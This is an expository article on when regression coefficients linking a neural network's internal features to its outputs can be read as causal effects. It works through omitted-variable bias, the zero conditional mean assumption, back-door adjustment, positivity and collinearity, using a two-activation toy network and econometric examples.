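# When regression coefficients between a neural network's internal features and its outputs can be read as causal

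## What would it mean for an internal feature to cause an output?

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers, called activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can record its activations on as many inputs as they like. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from these internals. One common method in the field is to record activations on many inputs, regress some quantity on them, and see which coefficients are large.

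When a network's output is regressed on an internal feature, a large positive coefficient shows that the output tends to be higher when the feature is higher. It does not by itself show that the feature causes the higher output, because the researcher fits the regression without altering the feature. Manipulability theories of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* (2001) describes as popular among social scientists and statisticians, treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". In this sense, an internal feature causes an output if altering the feature, while leaving alone everything that does not depend on it, would alter the output.

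### From a prompt to a score

Much of the evidence on this question comes from transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers). These vectors then go through a series of layers, each with two parts. The attention part carries information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately.

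Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it, so that a running sum builds up from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate and which does no processing of its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the sum out for any number of layers. For two layers it is

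h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂,

where h₀ is the embedding, a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of the two attention parts, and m₁ and m₂ those of the two MLPs. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities for the next token. In an example from Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, the language model Gemma-2-9B receives the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349.

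A forward pass is the network's whole computation on an input. The output Y in a regression is usually a single number from the end of that pass, such as the log-probability of one answer or the difference between the logits of two answers.

A forward pass is deterministic. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes a small network as a chain of functions, from the input to a first set of hidden activations, then to a second set, then to the output, so fixing the input fixes everything after it. Randomness comes from the choice of inputs. Activations vary across a dataset because the prompts vary, and two activations in the same layer can be correlated simply because earlier layers computed both from the same prompt.

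### Features, and what it takes to alter one

The single coordinates of an activation vector, often called neurons, are hard to interpret because many of them are active on several concepts that aren't obviously related. Researchers therefore also study directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of coordinates. A feature is a coordinate or direction treated as one variable. For example, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a combination of neurons in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model processes a mention or a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

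Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. This requirement is reasonable, but it makes features causal by definition, whereas a regression leaves that question open. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature only as a subspace of the activations, so any claim about its meaning or role needs separate evidence. Under this weaker definition, a feature may turn out to have no causal effect.

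A common way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second, much smaller kind of network, with two layers. Its encoder computes a strength for each entry in a large dictionary of features and sets negative strengths to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation x as a weighted sum,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where b is a fixed vector, each d is the direction of one feature and each f is its strength on the input at hand. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and also penalises large total strength, so most of the f's end up at zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 of them were active on any one token. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65%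 of the variance in the originals, which still leaves room for a good deal that the dictionary misses.

Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe what altering a feature would do. Y(d) is the output that would occur if the feature had the value d. If the bridge feature has strength 3 on some prompt, Y(3) is the output of the ordinary run and Y(0) is the output that would have occurred without the feature. The causal effect is a comparison of the two, for instance their difference. *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008) traces the formal idea to the statistician Jerzy Neyman's work on randomised experiments in 1923. It also states the standing difficulty that only one of the potential outcomes can ever be observed for any one unit, such as a patient who either took a drug or did not.

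A network is a more convenient patient. Since the forward pass is deterministic, a researcher can run the same prompt twice, once untouched and once with the feature altered. Such an alteration is an intervention, and it comes in several forms:

- Ablation switches something off, for example by setting a feature's strength to zero.
- Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation during the run. When Anthropic turned up the bridge feature in this way, Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge.
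- Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run, for example by copying an activation from a prompt about France into a run on a prompt about Turkey.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) requires any causal claim to be tested by intervening on the feature and measuring the resulting change. The altered run gives the potential outcome in question only under a further assumption, called consistency, which means that a given feature value leads to the same output whether it was set by an edit or arose in an ordinary run.

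The effect of a feature also depends on the intervention and the inputs. Removing a feature is a different intervention from doubling it, and its average effect over prompts about geography may differ from its average effect over prompts about cooking. Asiaee therefore has the researcher state both the population of inputs and the population of interventions before reporting a number. Without them, "the effect of this feature" does not specify an estimand, which is the exact quantity a study sets out to learn.

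### Three regressions that look alike

A regression coefficient is a weight in a prediction rule. Linear regression predicts the output Y as a constant plus a weighted sum of the regressors, using the constant and weights that give the smallest average squared error. If the coefficient on a feature is 0.5, the predicted output is 0.5 higher when the feature is one unit higher and the other regressors are the same. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this a predictive effect and warns that the question it answers "generally has nothing to do with causality".

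Interpretability researchers run at least three kinds of regression between a network's internal features and its outputs, and the results are easy to confuse. Refusal, where a language model declines a request, can illustrate all three.

A probe is a regression that predicts a label of the input from the network's activations. For example, a researcher might mark each prompt as harmful or harmless and train a classifier to predict the mark from a layer's activations. Other probes predict parts of speech or the sentiment of a sentence. The fit doesn't use the network's output, so a successful probe shows only that the information can be decoded from the layer, and later layers may not use it.

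Another regression predicts the network's own output from its activations. The researcher records whether the model refused, or the log-probability it gave to a refusal, and regresses that on the features. This regression presents the main difficulty, because the features and the output come from the same computation and the features do come before the output. Guo and colleagues fit regressions of this kind, with the log-probability of an answer as the output and the strength of an SAE feature as the regressor. They follow common usage in calling the fitted rule a probe too, so the word can refer to either kind of regression. A "refusal probe" might have learned to detect harmful prompts or to predict refusals, two tasks with different correct answers whenever the model complies with a harmful request.

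The last regression also predicts the output, but from a record of which components the researcher switched off. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, did this with image classifiers. In one network with 2,306 convolutional filters (small pattern detectors), they switched off a random tenth of the filters and measured how far the correct class's score exceeded the next highest score on a given image. They repeated this 50,000 times per image and regressed that margin on a string of ones and zeros, with a one for each filter left on and a zero for each filter switched off. Each coefficient estimates how much the margin would change if only that filter were switched off. To study refusal this way, a researcher would switch off random sets of components and regress the refusal score on the record of which were on or off.

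The last two regressions use the same arithmetic, but their regressors come from different sources. The prompts determine the activations, along with everything else in the network, whereas the researcher chooses the ablations by a random draw that has no connection with the rest of the computation.

### A network with two activations

A toy network shows how far apart a coefficient and an effect can be. It has two activations, A and B, in one layer, and the later layers compute the output as

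Y = 0·A + 2·B.

Nothing after this layer makes any use of A. But the two activations move together, and across the dataset

B = 0.9·A + v,

where v averages zero at every value of A. This second equation describes the data and is not part of the network's wiring. A and B sit side by side, so the network does not compute B from A. Earlier layers compute both from the prompt, and prompts that make A large tend to make B large. Nor is v noise inside the network, which has none. It is whatever differs in B between prompts that have the same A.

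Regressing Y on A gives a coefficient of 1.8, but changing A has no effect on Y.

On a prompt where A is 1 and B is 1.2, Y is 2.4. Setting A to zero while holding B fixed leaves Y at 2.4. If the coefficient of 1.8 were A's effect on Y, Y would fall to 0.6.

The coefficient of 1.8 is still correct for prediction. Among new prompts from the same source, those with A one unit higher will have outputs 1.8 higher on average, so someone who can see only A should predict that difference. For some purposes, prediction is enough. An operator who wants a warning before a model gives a wrong answer can use any feature that is correlated with wrong answers, whether or not it causes them, as long as the prompts keep coming from the same kind of source.

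An operator who tries to fix the toy network's wrong answers by turning down A will fix none of them. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, therefore treat the two steps separately. They look for SAE features associated with a model's errors on multiple-choice questions, then intervene on those features to see whether the answers change. Guo and colleagues describe the general problem as "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional." In their Turkish example, a standard importance score ranked one SAE feature first for the task, but removing it barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, with an edit only a quarter of the size. They chose this example after their main analyses, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

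Explaining an output, like editing a model, requires knowing the feature's causal effect. If a model refused because of a feature, the refusal depended on that feature, but a regression coefficient of 1.8 is possible even without any such dependence. Researchers often blur this distinction in their wording. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports, for example where a paper describes a probing result with a verb that suggests causation. They inferred the strength of each claim largely from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure is better read as a count of ambiguous claims than of false ones.

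## What does a regression identify when its error is mean independent of the features?

In the toy network, the coefficient of 1.8 is right as a prediction and wrong as an effect. Economists face the same problem when they regress wages on years of schooling, and their introductory textbooks commonly offer a condition under which the slope is causal. Write the regression as

Y = γ + λD + ε,

where D is the regressor, λ is its slope and ε is the error, the part of Y that the line leaves over. The condition is that ε averages zero at every value of D. Econometricians call this the zero conditional mean assumption. It is a case of mean independence, which requires only that the error have the same average, whatever that average is, at every value of D.

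Wooldridge's *Introductory Econometrics* illustrates the assumption with fertiliser and crop yields. In his account, it holds if a farmer chooses fertiliser amounts without regard to the quality of each plot, and fails if the better land gets more fertiliser. *On the Role of the Zero Conditional Mean Assumption for Causal Inference* (Crudu, Knaus and colleagues, 2022) shows that the assumption can hold exactly even in the second case. The slope then mixes the effect of the fertiliser with the effect of the land.

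### Deriving the slope from a causal model

Their argument begins with potential outcomes and works forward to the regression. Suppose that a unit's outcome, if D were set to d, would be

Y(d) = α + τd + βU.

The causal effect of one more unit of D is τ, the same for everyone. U is another cause of the outcome, one that the researcher hasn't measured, and β is its effect. In the paper's example Y is a wage, D is years of education and U is ability. Suppose also that the average of U changes with D along a straight line:

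E[U | D] = μ + δD.

The left-hand side is the average of U among units with a given value of D. If δ is positive, people with more education have more ability on average, for whatever reason.

Each person's U differs from that average by some remainder, ν, so U = μ + δD + ν. The remainder averages zero at every value of D, because it is a deviation from the average at that value. By consistency, the observed outcome is the potential outcome at the value D actually had, which gives Y = α + τD + βU. Substituting for U and collecting terms,

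Y = (α + βμ) + (τ + βδ)D + βν.

This has the form of the regression, with slope λ = τ + βδ and error ε = βν. Since ν averages zero at every value of D, so does βν. The zero conditional mean assumption therefore holds, but the slope differs from the causal effect τ by βδ.

The term βδ is the omitted-variable bias. It is the effect of the missing cause multiplied by the rate at which that cause changes with the regressor, so it is zero only if one of the two is zero. Data identify a quantity when, together with the stated assumptions, they determine its value. Here the data identify λ but not τ, because infinitely many combinations of τ and βδ add up to the same λ.

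The toy network is an example of this model, with A as the regressor and B as the omitted cause. It has τ = 0, β = 2 and δ = 0.9, so the slope is 0 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.

The bias can also hide an effect. If the later layers computed −1.8·A + 2·B, the slope on A would be zero. A researcher who screened features by their coefficients would then discard A, even though raising A by one unit with B held fixed would lower the output by 1.8.

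### Two quantities called the error

The reasoning in the fertiliser passage holds for the structural error, which is everything else that determines the output in the causal model, here βU. Land quality is an omitted cause and so belongs in that error, and if it rises with fertiliser, the error's average must rise too. The reasoning doesn't hold for the statistical error, which is the output minus its average given the regressor, here βν. The regression slope already includes the effect of the part of U that moves with D, so only the effect of the remainder is left in the statistical error.

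On the toy prompt where A is 1 and B is 1.2, the regression predicts 1.8 and the output is 2.4, so the statistical error is 0.6. The structural error, 2·B, is 2.4. Over all prompts with the same value of A, the statistical error averages zero and the structural error averages 1.8·A.

Crudu and colleagues checked the algebra by simulation. They drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 people each, in which each year of education raised wages by 100 and each unit of ability raised them by 1,000. Education had a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with ability, so δ was 1/4 and the predicted slope without ability was 100 + 1,000/4 = 350. The estimated slopes on education centred on 350 when they left ability out and on 100 when they included it. The covariance between the error and education centred on zero in both cases, so it could not be used to tell which regression was causal.

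A researcher also cannot find the omitted cause by inspecting the residuals, the sample counterparts of the statistical errors, because least squares with an intercept always makes them uncorrelated with the regressors. A plot of the residuals may show that the true relationship is curved, but it shows no sign of confounding if the confounded relationship is a straight line. More data does not help either, since it only gathers the estimates more tightly around 350.

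### When the assumption holds by arithmetic

In some regressions, the error is always mean independent of the features. Suppose D records only whether someone went to college. The regression has two coefficients and two groups to fit, so its line passes through both group averages. Each person's error is the difference between their outcome and their group's average, and these differences average zero within each group.

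A regression is saturated when it has a separate coefficient for every group its regressors can form. Crudu and colleagues give a second example, with college, good health and the product of the two as regressors. Counting the intercept, there are four coefficients for the four possible groups, so the error again averages zero in each. This assumption can't be enough for a causal reading, because every saturated regression would then be causal, and they remark that no economist would accept that for wages and college.

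They also simulated the binary case. The true effect was 2,000, but people with D equal to 1 had about 0.8 units more of the omitted cause. Each unit raised the outcome by 1,000, so the formula gives a slope of about 2,798. The simulated errors still averaged about zero in each group.

Suppose a researcher has a dictionary of a million SAE features, records whether one of them is active on each prompt, and regresses refusal on that binary variable. The regression is saturated, so its error is mean independent of the feature. The same is true for every other feature in the dictionary, including any that the later layers ignore and that therefore have no effect on refusal.

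Goel (2025), in *Estimator of What?*, distinguishes three quantities that a slope might stand for: the slope of the best-fitting line, the slope of the conditional average E[Y | D], and the causal effect. If the error is the deviation from the best-fitting line, its conditional mean is zero exactly when the conditional average is a straight line. This restricts the data when D takes many values. Assuming a zero conditional mean therefore makes the first two quantities equal, but it doesn't show that either equals the causal effect.

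Goel illustrates the distinction with a regression of birth weight on a baby's sex. The regression is saturated, so in any country its coefficient equals the difference in average weight between boys and other newborns. In Sweden, a baby's sex is close to a random draw, so Goel is willing to call this difference causal. In India, some parents abort female foetuses and mothers carrying boys may get better food and care, so the coefficient would also reflect those influences. The regression and its error have the same properties in both countries, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the data arose.

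### Control variables

The usual remedy for an omitted variable is to measure it and add it to the regression. That works for the variables added. It leaves the argument unchanged for those still missing, as Crudu and colleagues show in an appendix. Let X be a measured control that affects the outcome by φ, and let the average of U depend on both regressors:

Y(d) = α + τd + φX + βU,

E[U | D, X] = μ + δD + πX.

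The same substitution gives a slope of τ + βδ on D and φ + βπ on X. The slope on D is misprinted in the appendix as (τ + β)δ. That expression is zero when δ is zero, but the slope should then be τ.

But δ now means the rate at which U changes with D among units with the same X, and a good control shrinks it. In the paper's simulation, D, X and U all have variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 1/2, and D and U each have an effect of 1. With X in the regression, δ is 1/3 and the slope is about 1.33. If X also has an effect of 1, leaving it out would give a slope of 2. The control therefore removes two thirds of the bias here, and the error averages zero at every value of the regressors with or without the control.

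The coefficient on X is itself biased by βπ. So even if a researcher chooses nineteen features that make the coefficient on a twentieth causal, the other nineteen coefficients cannot all be read as effects. Crudu and colleagues find the same gap between error and effect in panel data and instrumental-variable regressions.

### An assumption that is enough

A causal reading needs an assumption about potential outcomes. The natural one is that they are mean independent of the regressor: for every value d,

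E[Y(d) | D] = E[Y(d)].

In words, if someone set D to d for every unit, those that started with a high D would have the same average outcome as those that started with a low one. Together with consistency this gives

E[Y | D = d] = E[Y(d) | D = d] = E[Y(d)].

The first step follows from consistency and the second from mean independence. The average output observed at d is therefore the average that would result from setting every unit to d, so differences between observed averages are average causal effects. In the linear model above, mean independence means that the structural error βU, rather than βν, has the same average at every value of D.

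The toy network violates this condition. If a researcher set A to 0 on every prompt, the output would still be 2·B, which averages 1.8 on prompts where A was originally 1 and 0 on prompts where A was already 0. The average outputs of the two groups would differ even with A set to the same value, so comparing the groups cannot isolate A's effect.

Crudu and colleagues also require consistency, which they call the stable unit treatment value assumption. Without it, even an unconfounded coefficient could mispredict the result of an edit.

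When the regression includes controls, mean independence has to hold only among units with the same control values. But to equate the coefficient with the causal effect, Goel also requires that the effect be the same for every unit and that the potential outcomes be linear in the controls. Neither condition is likely to hold in a neural network.

### What the slope averages when effects vary

A feature may matter a great deal on some prompts and not at all on others, or matter up to a certain strength and no further. A straight-line regression still returns a single number. Yitzhaki (1996), in *On Using Linear Regressions in Welfare Economics*, showed that this number is a weighted average of the slopes between neighbouring data points. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2024), in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*, prove a general version in which the slope of the conditional average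 at the value x gets the weight

ω(x) = Cov(1{D ≥ x}, D) / Var(D),

where 1{D ≥ x} is one if D is at least x and zero otherwise. The weights are never negative, they add up to one, and they peak at the average of D. The output Y does not appear in the formula, so the distribution of the regressor alone fixes the weights. If D has a normal distribution, the weights match its density and the coefficient is the plain average of the slopes.

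All of this holds with or without confounding. The slopes being averaged are causal only under a further assumption. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller assume that D is independent of all other causes of the outcome. In the toy network, the coefficient is an average of slopes that all equal 1.8, none of which is a causal effect.

Even without confounding, most of the weight can fall on strengths that an SAE feature rarely reaches, because these features are zero on most inputs and occasionally large. Suppose a feature has strength 0 on 90% of prompts, 1 on 9% and 10 on the remaining 1%, independently of everything else that affects the output, and that the output rises by 1 as the strength goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The formula puts 16% of the weight on the stretch from 0 to 1 and 84% on the flat stretch from 1 to 10. The coefficient is therefore 0.16, even though switching the feature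 off would lower the output by 1 on every prompt where it is active.

Yitzhaki noticed the same thing in household budgets, where the coefficient on income depends largely on the slopes among high-income groups. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller found that in two series of news about American defence spending, one huge value from the start of the Korean War shifted weight towards sharp military build-ups. They advise researchers to plot the weights, which requires only data on the regressor.

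Adding a squared term to account for a curve can make a regression's slopes misleading. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller show that if the true curve is not quadratic, the fitted slopes can put negative weight on some of the true ones. A fitted slope can then have the wrong sign even when every effect has the same sign, a case in which the plain linear coefficient has the right sign.

Adding controls introduces a second set of weights. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (2026) credits Angrist (1998) with emphasising that a regression with controls averages the effects at each setting of the controls, giving more weight to settings where the regressor varies more. For example, a set of prompts might be half geography and half cooking, with topic as the control and no confounding within either topic. The feature is active on half of the geography prompts,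 where it raises the output by 1, and on 1% of the cooking prompts, where it raises the output by 5. An on-off variable that is on with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for geography and about 0.01 for cooking. Geography therefore gets about 96% of the weight, and the coefficient is about 1.15, although the feature's average effect over all prompts is 3.

Słoczyński (2018), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, shows that with an on-off treatment and suitable linearity, the coefficient is a weighted average of the average effect on treated units and the average effect on untreated units. The smaller a group is, the more weight its effect gets. He applied this to a job-training programme whose trainees made up 1.1% of the sample. The regression coefficient for earnings was +$794, while his estimates of the average effect were +$796 for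 the trainees, −$4,996 for everyone else and −$4,930 for the whole sample. The effect on the trainees therefore had 99.96% of the weight. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, gives a less extreme example, in which 13% of job postings offer remote work and the effect for those postings gets 81% of the weight.

When a feature is rarely active, nearly all prompts are untreated. A regression with controls, if it is causal at all, will then mostly reflect what removing the feature would do on the few prompts where it is active. Someone who plans to steer a model by switching the feature on in other prompts needs the effect on the untreated prompts, and the coefficient could even have the opposite sign from that effect.

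*Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (Kunievsky, 2025) identifies a further problem with continuous controls. The coefficient is a proper weighted average if the regressor's average, given the controls, is linear in them. Otherwise, the weights shrink and a bias term can appear, even if there is no confounding and the controls affect the outcome linearly. An SAE feature's average is unlikely to be linear in the other features, because the encoder sets negative strengths to zero.

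Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causal inference, argues in *PEARL Comments Angrist Pischke* (2019) that it is backwards to run a regression and then ask whether the result "has a causal interpretation". He thinks a researcher should first state the causal quantity and then ask whether the data can supply it. The geography example supports him. A researcher who wanted the average effect of 3 could estimate the effect within each topic and average the two, and would not need the 1.15.

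### Was the error always meant to be structural?

A defender of the textbooks could answer that Crudu and colleagues' criticism applies to a different error term from the one the textbooks mean. Chen and Pearl (2013), in *Regression and Causation*, describe the tradition behind this answer. In the 1940s the economist Trygve Haavelmo treated an economic equation as a description of a hypothetical experiment. The slope β in Y = βX + ε is then the change in average Y when someone sets X one unit higher, and ε stands for all the other direct causes of Y. On this reading, the zero conditional mean assumption is a causal assumption that does rule out confounding. The fertiliser passage is then correct, since land quality is part of the error and its average rises with fertiliser.

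Crudu and colleagues argue that calling a model structural doesn't settle which error has to average zero. Their model can be written as Y = α + τD + βU or as Y = γ + λD + ε, and they maintain that "both equations represent the same structural model".

This claim is too strong. In the toy network, the equations Y = 2·B and Y = 1.8·A + 2·v agree on every ordinary run. But on the prompt where A is 1 and B is 1.2, setting A to zero leaves the output at 2.4, as Y = 2·B implies. The other equation gives 0.6 if v stays at 0.3. It gives 2.4 only if v rises to 1.2, and an error that changes whenever someone edits A does not represent other causes held fixed. By Haavelmo's standard, only Y = 2·B is structural.

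So the defender is right about the mathematics if the textbooks keep to the structural definition. Chen and Pearl examined six of them and found that most do not. Only two, by Stock and Watson and by Wooldridge, state that the equation is meant to be causal. Hill, Griffiths and Lim define the error as Y minus its conditional average and later require it to be uncorrelated with the regressor, which their definition already guarantees. Greene asks whether the coefficient on college measures the value of college, and answers no if the people who go would have earned more anyway. Chen and Pearl reply that the structural coefficient does measure that value, but the regression estimates it incorrectly. None of the six has separate notation for the average of Y when X is observed and the average when X is set.

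Experts share this confusion. In 1992, the econometrician Arthur Goldberger explained that βx was the expected value of Y "if x were fixed". The statistician Nanny Wermuth objected that this could not be right because βx did not equal the conditional average of Y.

Goel checked newer editions of Stock and Watson (2019) and Wooldridge (2025) and concluded that both still derive causal effects from the zero conditional mean assumption. This criticism is fair if the error is the deviation from the best-fitting line, as in Goel's notation. It is less fair to Stock and Watson, who tie the assumption to random or as-if random assignment, which is a causal idea. Their readers must still infer that the assumption concerns the structural error.

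The textbook claim holds if the error is read as structural, but this reading requires more information. A researcher can compute the statistical error from D and Y alone, while the structural error depends on what else causes the output and how those other causes vary with D. For a neural network, that information has to come from its internal connections or from experiments on it.

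## Does recording every activation remove the confounding?

A researcher can record every cause that acts inside a neural network, whereas an economist who suspects that ability biases the estimated return to schooling may have no way to measure ability. The omitted cause in the toy network was B, an activation in the same layer as A, and anyone could have added it to the regression. A defender of regression could therefore propose recording every activation and including them all in the regression.

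### The full-layer argument

Let h be the list of all residual-stream activations at one layer, at every token position up to the one where the model makes its prediction. The later layers compute the output from h and nothing else, so Y = f(h), where f is the rest of the network. If someone set the layer to h by hand, the later layers would receive the same numbers and return the same output. In ordinary runs where the layer has the value h, the output is also f(h) every time. So

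E[Y | h] = f(h) = Y(h)

for every h that occurs in some ordinary run. Consistency holds, and the potential outcome Y(h) is the same number for every prompt, so it cannot vary with the state that a prompt would have produced by itself. No omitted cause remains.

The argument requires recording the layer's vectors at every token position. Attention moves information between positions, so some of it can reach the output without passing through the last token's vector at a middle layer. A regression on that vector alone could fit perfectly without revealing these other routes. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard transformer language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same last-token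 vector at any layer they checked. That vector therefore identifies the prompt, which determines the output, so on ordinary runs Y is an exact function of the last token's vector alone. But if a researcher copied in the vector from another prompt and left the earlier positions unchanged, the later layers would read a mixture of two prompts, and the output could differ from what that function predicts. The full-layer equation is causal because every route from input to output passes through h.

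For two prompts of equal length with states h and h′, the difference f(h′) − f(h) is the effect of replacing the whole layer, which is equivalent to running the other prompt. But interpretability researchers usually want the effect of changing one feature while the rest of the layer stays the same. Calculating this effect requires the value of f at a combination of activations that may never have occurred.

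### Back-door adjustment within a layer

The standard method for isolating one variable is back-door adjustment, due to Judea Pearl. It starts from a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A back-door path is a route between the feature and the output that starts with an arrow pointing into the feature. In the toy network, A ← prompt → B → Y is such a path, and it produces the misleading 1.8. The back-door criterion requires a set of controls that blocks every such path and contains nothing that the feature itself affects. If B meets the criterion, the average output with A set to a is

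E[Y(a)] = the average, over all prompts, of E[Y | A = a, B].

The values of B come from the whole dataset, not only from prompts where A equals a. In the toy network the inner term is 2·B, so the result is the same for every a, and A correctly gets no effect. Averaging over only the prompts where A equals a would give 1.8·a.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that the same formula defines the partial dependence plot, a common graph for explaining predictive models. To draw one, an analyst sets an input to the same value in every case, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. Zhao and Hastie conclude that the plot shows a causal effect if the model predicts well and the remaining inputs satisfy the back-door criterion, which takes outside knowledge to check. To study air pollution and house prices around Boston, they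 had to assume that pollution caused none of the other recorded variables, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that those variables blocked every back-door path.

A neural network's code specifies its causal diagram. Activations in the same layer do not affect each other, and every back-door path from one activation to the output runs back towards the input and then forward through the other activations in that layer. Those other activations therefore satisfy the back-door criterion.

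*CRAFT* (2026), which looks for the attention heads behind errors in medical models that read images and text, reaches the opposite conclusion for a single head. It assumes that the head's activation and the output have a hidden common cause, including factors such as overlapping words and ambiguous images, and argues that no observational adjustment can remove it because it is neither measurable nor finite-dimensional. But these factors are properties of the input and reach the head only through the activations of the layer below, which are finite in number and can be recorded. Controlling for those activations would block the path. *CRAFT* is still right that adjustment fails, but the reason is that the same activations determine the head's output exactly, so it cannot vary between runs with the same control values.

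### Controls that leave the feature no room to vary

That reason is a failure of positivity. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) lists positivity, consistency and the absence of confounding as the three assumptions behind the adjustment formula. Positivity requires each feature value of interest to occur at every setting of the controls found in the population. If a value a never occurs with one of those settings b, E[Y | A = a, B = b] is an average over no cases, and the formula has an undefined term.

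Adding controls reduces the risk of omitting a confounder, but it also brings the controls closer to predicting the treatment perfectly, as D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) describe in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*. This is a problem because many estimators need the probability of treatment, given the controls, to stay between some η and 1 − η. D'Amour and colleagues show that when this condition holds, no classifier can guess the treatment from the controls with accuracy above 1 − η. A probe can therefore be used to check the condition in a network. If a feature is active on half the prompts and a probe on the rest of the layer detects it with 99.9% accuracy, η is at most 0.001.

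They also derive a limit on how far the controls can differ between treated and untreated cases. With 10,000 uncorrelated controls of variance 1, a feature active on half the prompts and η = 0.1, the average control can differ by at most about 0.027 between prompts with and without the feature. Correlation among activations loosens this limit but not the one on classifiers.

In a language model the failure can be total. The result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that controlling for the last token's vector fixes the prompt, and therefore the state at every other position. Chatton and colleagues distinguish gaps that arise by chance in a sample from structural gaps, where a combination of values cannot occur in the population. More data can fill only the chance gaps, and the gaps left by a fixed prompt are all structural.

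The toy network shows what regression does in this situation. As long as v varies, regressing Y on both A and B returns coefficients of 0 and 2, because no other pair fits every prompt. If v is zero on every prompt, then B is always 0.9·A and Y is always 1.8·A. The prediction a·A + b·B equals (a + 0.9b)·A, so every pair with

a + 0.9b = 1.8

fits perfectly. The pairs (0, 2), (1.8, 0) and (−1.8, 4) all do. These data cannot distinguish a network that uses only B from one that uses only A.

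This does not contradict the theorem that Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, because one of the theorem's assumptions fails here. They show that if the inputs include every direct cause of the outcome and none of its effects, and the model matches the data's conditional probabilities exactly, then changing an input changes the average prediction if and only if that input is a direct cause. They also assume faithfulness, which means that every statistical independence in the data reflects the causal diagram. Faithfulness fails when v is zero, because the output is then independent of B once A is known, even though B is the only activation that the later layers use.

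### What software reports when the data cannot decide

Many regression programs return an answer anyway. A common choice among equally good fits is the smallest-norm solution, the pair with the smallest a² + b². Here that pair is about (0.99, 0.90), so the unused activation gets a slightly larger coefficient than the only one that affects the output. Gradient descent started from zero ends at the same pair. Regressions often have many equally good fits because a layer can hold more numbers than a dataset has prompts. In a model whose residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, a 20-token prompt has 81,920 activations at each layer.

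Ridge regression, a common remedy, adds a penalty on the squared coefficients. It can divide credit wrongly between A and B even when v varies. Suppose A has variance 1, v has variance 0.01, and the regression minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty of 0.01·(a² + b²). The coefficients are then 0.64 for A and 1.29 for B, and the fit still explains 99.8% of the variance in the output. If v had variance 1, the same penalty would give coefficients of 0.02 and 1.98. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the regression has credited the right activation.

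Statisticians measure this kind of overlap, called collinearity, with the variance inflation factor, which is how many times larger the overlap makes a coefficient's sampling variance. It equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² measures how well the other regressors predict the one in question. For B in the example with a variance of 0.01 for v, it is 82. *Polynomial Regression As an Alternative to Neural Nets* (2018) measured it among the units of three networks with three dense layers each. In one network it averaged 4.4 in the first layer, 54 in the second and about 3 × 10¹³ in the third. A factor of 54 corresponds to an R² of about 0.98, and one in the trillions means exact dependence up to rounding, as happens when a layer's outputs are probabilities that add up to one. These networks were not transformers, so the figures show only that such overlap can be severe.

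A model can still separate the effects of highly correlated inputs. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) trained neural networks on two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, only one of which affected the outcome. The estimated effects started near zero, as they would under a heavy penalty, and moved during training to the correct values of 1 and 0. This was possible because each input still has 19% of its variance left when the other is fixed. If the inputs were exactly dependent, no variance would be left, and no amount of training would separate their effects.

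### Recording less brings the bias back

A researcher could restore positivity by controlling for fewer variables. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) does this for studies of real-world treatments in which a text's content is a confounder. It describes the text with SAE features and controls only for a small subset that correlates with the treatment, partly because overlap shrinks as controls are added.

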